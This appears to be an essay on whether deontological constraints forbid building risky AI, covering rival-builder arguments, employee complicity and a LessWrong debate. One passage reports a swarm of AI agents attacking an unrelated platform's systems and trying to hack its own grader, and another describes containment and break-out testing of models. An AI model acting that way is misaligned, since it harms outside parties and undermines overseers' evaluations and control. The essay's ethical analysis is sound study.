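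One commenter objected that rules exist to coordinate people who disagree, so a rule must apply even to people who think it gives the wrong answer. If each developer applies a rule about danger using his own estimate, it will restrain only the pessimists. The author answered that a rule can apply to everybody and still depend on what each person intends or believes. For example, a host can forbid all his guests to smash his glasses on purpose. A ban on lying can also apply to everybody, but when two people make the same false statement, perhaps only one of them is lying.

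Another commenter thought that "thou shalt not kill" is powerful because it is short and clear, and that a community can't organise itself around a version full of qualifications. The author replied that the short version is less clear than it looks. People drive knowing they might kill someone, and they don't think the commandment forbids driving.

The author is right that with glasses and lies, most of the wrong is in what the person meant to do. Danger is different, because someone who underestimates a risk still exposes other people to all of it. Suppose two developers have the same test results, which support a 0.1 chance that a new model will kill everyone, and both release it. The first reads the results carefully and believes them. The second skims the summary, finds it depressing, and sincerely concludes that the risk is one in a billion.

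If the constraint refers to what people actually believe, only the first developer has breached it, and only because he read the results. Developers would then have a reason not to read their results, like Tenenbaum's host who avoids phoning his guests. The forum author could still criticise the second developer for thinking carelessly, but the people that developer endangered could complain only about how he formed his belief, not about what he did to them.

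It would be better for the constraint to refer to what the evidence supports, including any evidence that a careful person in the developer's position would have gathered. The second developer would then breach it too, but a developer who investigated thoroughly and was misled by the results in a way nobody could have detected would not. This preserves the best point in the forum argument, that it's unfair to accuse people of breaking a rule because of facts they could not have discovered. It also fits Anscombe's remark that unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities can turn a killing into murder.

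Developers who judge the evidence themselves have a great deal to gain from a low estimate of the risk. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. He wants people without a conflict of interest to share in the decision and independent reviewers to examine the case for it. He would also require the benefits to exceed the costs by a wide margin, perhaps ten to one, in case the calculations are wrong. The laboratory's machine, at eighteen to one, would pass that test. But the margin does little to protect bystanders if the calculations are correct.

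Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. The best would be a mathematical proof that disaster is impossible, which he thinks nobody can give for AI. The second best is a theory good enough to estimate the risk precisely, as nuclear physicists may have. The third is a safety case that scientists broadly accept, meaning an argument, backed by tests, that dangerous behaviour can't happen. The weakest is what he calls "vibes", meaning that people have used a system a little and it seemed fine.

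### What the developers have committed themselves to

The leading developers acknowledge the danger. Amodei lists losing control of AI systems among AI's serious risks and calls building AI too fast "reckless". An incident in July 2026 especially alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform unrelated to their task, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei thinks a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as worrying that nobody is prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

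OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as people intend, to prevent harm. It therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind several layers of containment, and has its strongest models try to break out. A model has to pass a safety review before staff may use it for practical work, and another before public release. The company has also begun to write safety cases, but it describes them as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

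Both companies have also made promises that resemble constraints. OpenAI says it would sooner give up on superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control over the future (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). This promise sounds absolute because it makes no exception for large benefits, so it raises Huemer's question to absolutists about how high a chance of losing control is too high. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise depends on what Anthropic believes, so it has the same weakness as the forum post's rule. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong.

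On the Intention view, the companies don't breach the constraint by taking these risks, however large they are. Their duties come from proportionality and, if Walzer is right, include bearing the burden of extra care themselves. OpenAI's pause in September, which it says came at a "real competitive cost", is roughly this kind of sacrifice, though it may also harm patients who are waiting for cures.

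On the Combined view, expected results decide the matter, so the companies would have to wait whenever waiting saved more lives than it lost. The view would also favour taking a 1% risk of killing everyone if that would save more than 80 million people and there were no safer way to save them. On the Act view, a company breaches the constraint only if its system kills people, and if the system killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold the company to account.

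The Endangerment view is the most demanding. The companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, so they can't plead ignorance. If their evidence supports a serious chance of mass death, going ahead falls under the constraint even if everything turns out well. They could defend themselves by showing that the risk is trivial. Otherwise they would have to argue that the benefits justify endangering billions of people, most of whom are in no immediate danger of dying and haven't consented to the risk.

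They would also have to make this case earlier than when they release a product. OpenAI confines its models during training because it doesn't yet trust them, so training itself may be the dangerous act. Altman seems to accept this. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control.

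A developer that holds itself to that standard needs to decide beforehand what would count as failing it, because a company that has already spent billions on a model will be tempted to judge the case strong enough. Saunders recommends that companies racing to build AI write down the conditions under which they would stop and how they would do it.

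## Does it matter that others will build it anyway?

A company that has decided when it would stop may still expect a less careful competitor to carry on. Suppose the laboratory has a rival whose machine has a 0.8 chance of curing the disease and a 0.2 chance of killing the same million bystanders. The rival will start its machine tomorrow unless the laboratory starts its own today, with the usual 0.1 chance of killing them.

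If the staff go first, each bystander's chance of being killed falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and each patient's chance of survival rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The expected death toll falls from 600,000 to 300,000. Starting the machine improves everyone's prospects here, whereas in the original case it made the bystanders' prospects worse.

On the Intention view and the Combined view, the staff still don't breach the constraint, and they now have a better reason to go ahead. On the Act view, they kill the bystanders if their own machine fails, but only fail to prevent the deaths if the rival's machine fails. Some defenders of the Act view make an exception for hastening an imminent death, but it would rarely apply here. If the two machines fail independently, there is a 0.08 chance that the laboratory kills a million people whom the rival would have spared, and only a 0.02 chance that it kills people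 who would have died the next day.

A deontologist who gives each death she causes ten times the weight of a death she fails to prevent would start the original machine, because it saves eighteen people in expectation for each one it kills. But with a rival ready to act, the patients will probably get their cure whatever the staff do. By going first, the staff prevent 400,000 deaths in expectation (200,000 from the disease and 200,000 from the rival's machine) and cause 100,000, a ratio of only four to one. The same deontologist would therefore leave the machine off and let the rival double the danger to the bystanders.

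The bystanders would presumably be appalled. If the constraint exists to protect potential victims, it can hardly forbid something they all have reason to want. Unruh's version avoids forbidding this, because it requires special justification for causing harm only when doing so increases somebody's risk. But it also permits the ambulance to run over pedestrians. If the constraint instead concerns each person's responsibility for their own conduct, the staff can say that they must not kill and that the rival is responsible for what the rival does.

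On the Endangerment view, it is unclear whether the staff endanger people when they reduce the danger those people face. The parent who throws a child from a burning building doesn't seem to endanger the child. Tenenbaum's approach suggests the answer depends on what the staff know. If they know the rival will go ahead, they can set out to halve the danger. If they only suspect it, they are endangering people in the hope of preventing something worse, which is a different act and harder to justify.

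### Jim and the villagers

Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in 1973. Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in a small South American town and finds twenty people tied up against a wall. The captain in charge plans to have them shot as a warning to other protesters. In honour of Jim's visit, he offers to let Jim shoot one of them, and promises to free the rest if he does. If Jim refuses, the captain's man Pedro will shoot all twenty. The prisoners and the other villagers beg Jim to accept.

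Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. He objected that consequentialism makes this obvious by treating people as equally responsible for what they do and what they fail to prevent. Williams thought that if Jim refuses and Pedro kills the prisoners, it is misleading to say that Jim brought about their deaths through Pedro.

Jim would leave nobody worse off by shooting a prisoner, because whichever one he shot would have died anyway, while the laboratory might kill a million people who would have lived. But Jim has to aim at a man's death, which the laboratory's staff do not do. An absolutist who holds the Intention view must therefore forbid Jim to shoot but may allow the laboratory to start its machine. It is hard to believe that a constraint should rule out Jim's act rather than the laboratory's. A moderate can avoid this conclusion by allowing Jim to kill one person to save nineteen,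 especially when that person would die anyway.

### Murder or surgery?

Some of the people who worry most about AI disagree about a real version of the rival case. In 2025, in a LessWrong thread titled *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin criticised Anthropic's employees for releasing ever more powerful systems when colleagues, including the chief executive, saw a double-digit chance that the technology would cause human extinction. One commenter imagined an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI and 30% if another company does, the same ratio as between the two machines.

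Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, and Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, then argued at length. Pace writes in his profile on the site that "It is wrong to directly cause the end of the world", even for people who are fatalistic about the future. He argued that building a doomsday machine is forbidden in the same way as murder, but is far worse. Even if several people are already planning to murder Bob, he said, nobody else may try to murder him by a method slightly less likely to succeed. He also said that if an assassin offers to kill one person instead of two on condition that somebody else kills the other, anyone who accepts should still be prosecuted for murder. The assassin example resembles Jim's case with fewer prisoners, and Pace judged it more strictly than Williams judged Jim's.

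Nanda replied that murder was the wrong comparison. Someone who decides not to kill Bob normally leaves him alive, but if one company stops building AI, another may build it and everyone may die anyway. He added that Anthropic doesn't intend to kill anyone. He compared the company instead to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness, which adds a new risk of death but lowers the total risk. Pace answered that surgeons may not operate on people who haven't agreed to it.

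Nanda then proposed an exception. If a terrible outcome may well happen anyway, and someone believes they can make it less likely even after allowing for their own biases, it can be permissible to act in ways that also add to the danger. For example, he didn't want nuclear states to disarm unilaterally, although keeping the weapons risks a catastrophe. Pace was unsure, but thought that if a nuclear war really threatened human survival, disarming might be the ethical choice. Nanda's position depended heavily on there being other builders. If only one company could cause extinction and it could simply stop, he would consider it highly reckless to carry on.

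Neither comparison quite fits the laboratory. Bob's murderers want him dead, so his case doesn't show what people may do when they only risk a death, and the surgeon can ask the patient first. Russian roulette is closer. Suppose a man is about to point a six-chamber revolver with two bullets in it at a sleeping stranger and pull the trigger, and the only way to stop him is to do the same first with one bullet. That would cut the stranger's risk from one in three to one in six. If there were no other way, and no time to wake her, pulling the trigger seems permissible and perhaps even kind. But anyone who later claimed to have been in that position would need very good evidence.

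Pace's defence of the rule relies on a similar suspicion. He agreed with Nanda that consequences are what ultimately matter, but he supported firm rules because people are bad at predicting the effects of breaking them, and because people looking back at a disaster often find that the easiest time to stop was before they broke the rule. Nanda answered that this only moves the disagreement, since people can argue about a rule's consequences as easily as an act's. Nanda seems right, but a company that earns billions from continuing is badly placed to judge whether it qualifies for an exception, and his allowance for bias leaves that judgement to the company.

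### Asking to be stopped

Pace allowed that a builder's conduct might be only "morally murky" rather than evil in two situations. In the first, a company would promise never to develop or release the most advanced systems, its employees would promise not to do so elsewhere, and it would use its work to raise public awareness of the danger. In the second, a company would loudly announce that it was building a potential doomsday machine, that the public should shut down its whole industry, and that it would otherwise stay in the race and try to improve it. The company would also have to lobby seriously for the shutdown.

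Nanda took this to mean that they agreed in principle and disagreed about what counted as a good enough reason. Another commenter thought he had misunderstood, and gave two reasons why the announcement matters. The first was that it resembles asking for consent, because the company has told society what it is doing and has tried to get society to stop it. The second was that everyone would be better off if every company did the same. Nanda found this reasonable and was happy to hold Anthropic to the second standard, but he doubted the comparison with consent because governments often fail to express what their citizens would want if they were well informed. Another reply warned him against concluding that Pace would let companies build such machines as long as they asked first.

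The comparison with consent does seem weak, since a population that fails to pass a law hasn't agreed to the risk, particularly when the companies the law would restrain are lobbying against it. But public honesty also gives people a chance to stop everyone at once, including the rival, and so tests the builder's excuse that others will build it anyway. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down goes part of the way towards the announcement Pace described.

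### When others have already broken the rule

Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) tries to work out where such rules come from. Like Pace, he starts from consequences. He argues that nobody should assassinate an elected leader, even a terrible one, because far more people believe they can foresee the good results than really can. Even the few who can should refrain, since the only stable rule is one that everybody follows.

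This suggests that people should act as they would want everyone to act. But Alexander points out that wars would end if every country abolished its army, while it would be disastrous if only Ukraine did. He therefore considers a weaker rule, that nobody should be the first to break a working norm. That rule lets Ukraine keep its army, but it also seems to let Alexander mislead his readers to raise money for a good charity, since many other people already spread misinformation online.

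Alexander ends by proposing that people shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that following it would mean cooperating while an enemy takes advantage. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because its enemy would certainly keep one, but Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other people's misinformation doesn't mean he is sure to lose.

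Alexander isn't satisfied with this. If being honest lost him 10% of his subscribers, he thinks he would have to stay honest, but he can't say what percentage would change the answer, or whether any would. He also can't say exactly when a norm has stopped working. Several people have tried to assassinate President Trump, and Alexander doesn't think this entitles anyone to retaliate in kind, though he is sure some paranoid person would think it does.

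The norm against supporting AI companies has broken down, since they have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. So Alexander tentatively concludes that people who help the most responsible company don't violate a constraint. But he notices that the same reasoning would let someone become a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the others. To condemn the guard, he would have to insist that people act as if everyone would follow the rule, which would also require Ukraine to disarm.

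One way to separate these cases is by who gets hurt. Ukraine's army fights the people who broke the norm against invasion, whereas the camp's prisoners have broken no norm. People who break a norm may lose its protection without anyone else losing it. By this test the laboratory is closer to the guard than to Ukraine, because the bystanders are not to blame for the rival's recklessness. This doesn't prove that the laboratory must hold back, since going first still makes the bystanders safer. But the staff must justify going first by that benefit to the bystanders, not by the rival's bad behaviour alone.

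### Taking a job at the dangerous company

Williams had a second case, less famous than Jim's but closer to an ordinary career decision. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, needs work to support his family. An older colleague can get him a job developing such weapons. If George turns it down, it will go to someone who would pursue the research much more eagerly. Consequentialism seems to imply that George should take the job and work slowly. Williams was much less willing to accept this than the verdict about Jim, because it would require George to spend his working life on something he deeply opposes.

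The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar choice in 2025, when he left the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic might cause this or play an important part in it. He said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also thought that AI's medical and economic benefits didn't currently justify building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, the only viable justification was that somebody else might build it anyway.

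He joined because he thought that working there might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well, and that the company probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. A leading AI company can publish safety research on the most advanced models, set an example for the industry and give governments credible evidence of danger. He weighed these benefits against Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He said his decision didn't depend on the company being good overall. Someone who joins a harmful institution will by default strengthen whatever it does, but a particular job may counteract the harm, and he had a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers at such companies were acting rightly.

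Carlsmith also considered the argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. On this argument, each company would be better off if all of them held back, so each should act on the policy it wants the others to adopt. He replied that some competitors intend to race whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on Anthropic's, so if Anthropic held back, it would not be acting on a policy they share.

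Carlsmith's reasons justify his own job much better than they justify Anthropic's existence. If George had taken a job making the weapons less likely to leak, most people would think better of him. But a safer and more appealing Claude also helps Anthropic compete, so Carlsmith's work may be less separate from the race than a safety inspector's would be. He accepted that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. He also decided to accept shares in the company for now, and acknowledged that they gave him a financial interest in its success.

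### One employee's share

Most employees can say that the company would build the same thing without them. Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a victim at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If only the effects of a single act could make it wrong, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

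Suppose the laboratory has a thousand employees and could run the machine with nine hundred. No individual can prevent the gamble by resigning, but any 101 can by resigning together. An employee who considers only her own resignation will always find it pointless. Parfit's reasoning also applies to the two laboratories. Neither can make the bystanders safe by holding back alone, but the bystanders would be safe if both held back, so the laboratories are together responsible for the danger.

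Christopher Kutz reached a similar conclusion in *Complicity* (2000), but his argument doesn't depend on any individual having made a difference. His central example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many planes that no airman's contribution affected whether the city burned. Kutz held that people are accountable for the harm a group does if they intentionally take part in what the group is doing. On this view, each airman is accountable because he meant to do his part in the raid.

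At an AI company, this covers far more people than the few who decide to start a training run. It probably includes Carlsmith, since designing Claude's character is part of building Claude. Pace made a similar point in the thread about an official in a genocidal party who handles paperwork and doesn't want a genocide. But the airmen were trying to burn a city, while the company's employees are trying to build a useful product. On the Intention view and the Combined view, the employees have no murderous project to be complicit in. Complicity is a serious charge against them only if the company's conduct is wrong for some other reason, as it may be on the Endangerment view.

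Employees have another defence under the Act view, since some of its defenders don't count enabling another person to kill as causing a death. This defence is more plausible for a supplier who sells the laboratory its electricity than for an engineer who builds the machine. The engineer and the person who presses the button are carrying out one plan, and it would be strange if dividing the work among a thousand people meant that almost none of them endangered anybody.

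Someone can share responsibility for what a group does and still be right to join it. A doctor who joins a brutal prison's staff to treat the inmates shares some responsibility for the prison, but may be right to go. Carlsmith's position could be similar, but he can't plead ignorance. The rule in *Deontological bars should reference the actor’s beliefs* excuses supporters who sincerely think their company is safe, but under it he is among the people with the most to justify.

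### How sure is the rival's machine?

All of these defences depend on the prediction that the rival will go ahead if the staff hold back. Suppose the staff put the chance of that at *q*. Each bystander faces a risk of 0.2 × *q* if the staff do nothing and 0.1 if they start their machine. Starting it makes the bystanders safer only if *q* is above one half. If *q* is 0.4, starting it raises the risk from 0.08 to 0.1, and the staff are once again endangering one group of people for the benefit of another.

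The staff also have to be confident that going first will stop the rival. As someone replied in Samin's thread, other companies won't necessarily give up just because Anthropic has built the technology. If the rival starts its machine anyway, the bystanders face both risks, and their chance of being killed rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28. Even if the rival is certain to act when the staff hold back, going first lowers the bystanders' risk only if it has a better than 44% chance of stopping the rival. Hurrying could also raise the risk from the laboratory's own machine above 0.1.

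Nanda thought disaster was plausible and avoidable, so he wanted people to be free to reduce the risk in whatever way worked. Pace objected to treating even the technology as inevitable, since governments could ban the largest training runs. He compared people who assume that someone will build it to a general who says that war is coming whatever anyone does, and so never takes responsibility for starting one.

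Others in the thread disagreed about how much one company's withdrawal would achieve. A machine learning expert who had stopped advancing AI about ten years earlier couldn't tell whether quitting had slowed anything down. Another person guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the most advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later, because most competitors were following their lead. That was only a guess, but people who measure how far ahead the leaders are often miss that competitors may depend on following them. A competitor a few months behind might catch up quickly if the leaders stopped, or might slow down because it had nobody left to copy.

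The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two laboratories each believe that their own machine is the safer one and that the other laboratory will go ahead. Each then has a reason to hurry, and each one's preparations confirm the other's fears. A rule that lets anyone build a dangerous machine to forestall a worse one would permit both to try, even though at most one of them can be right that its machine is safer.

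Even an accurate prediction can go out of date. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left late in 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.
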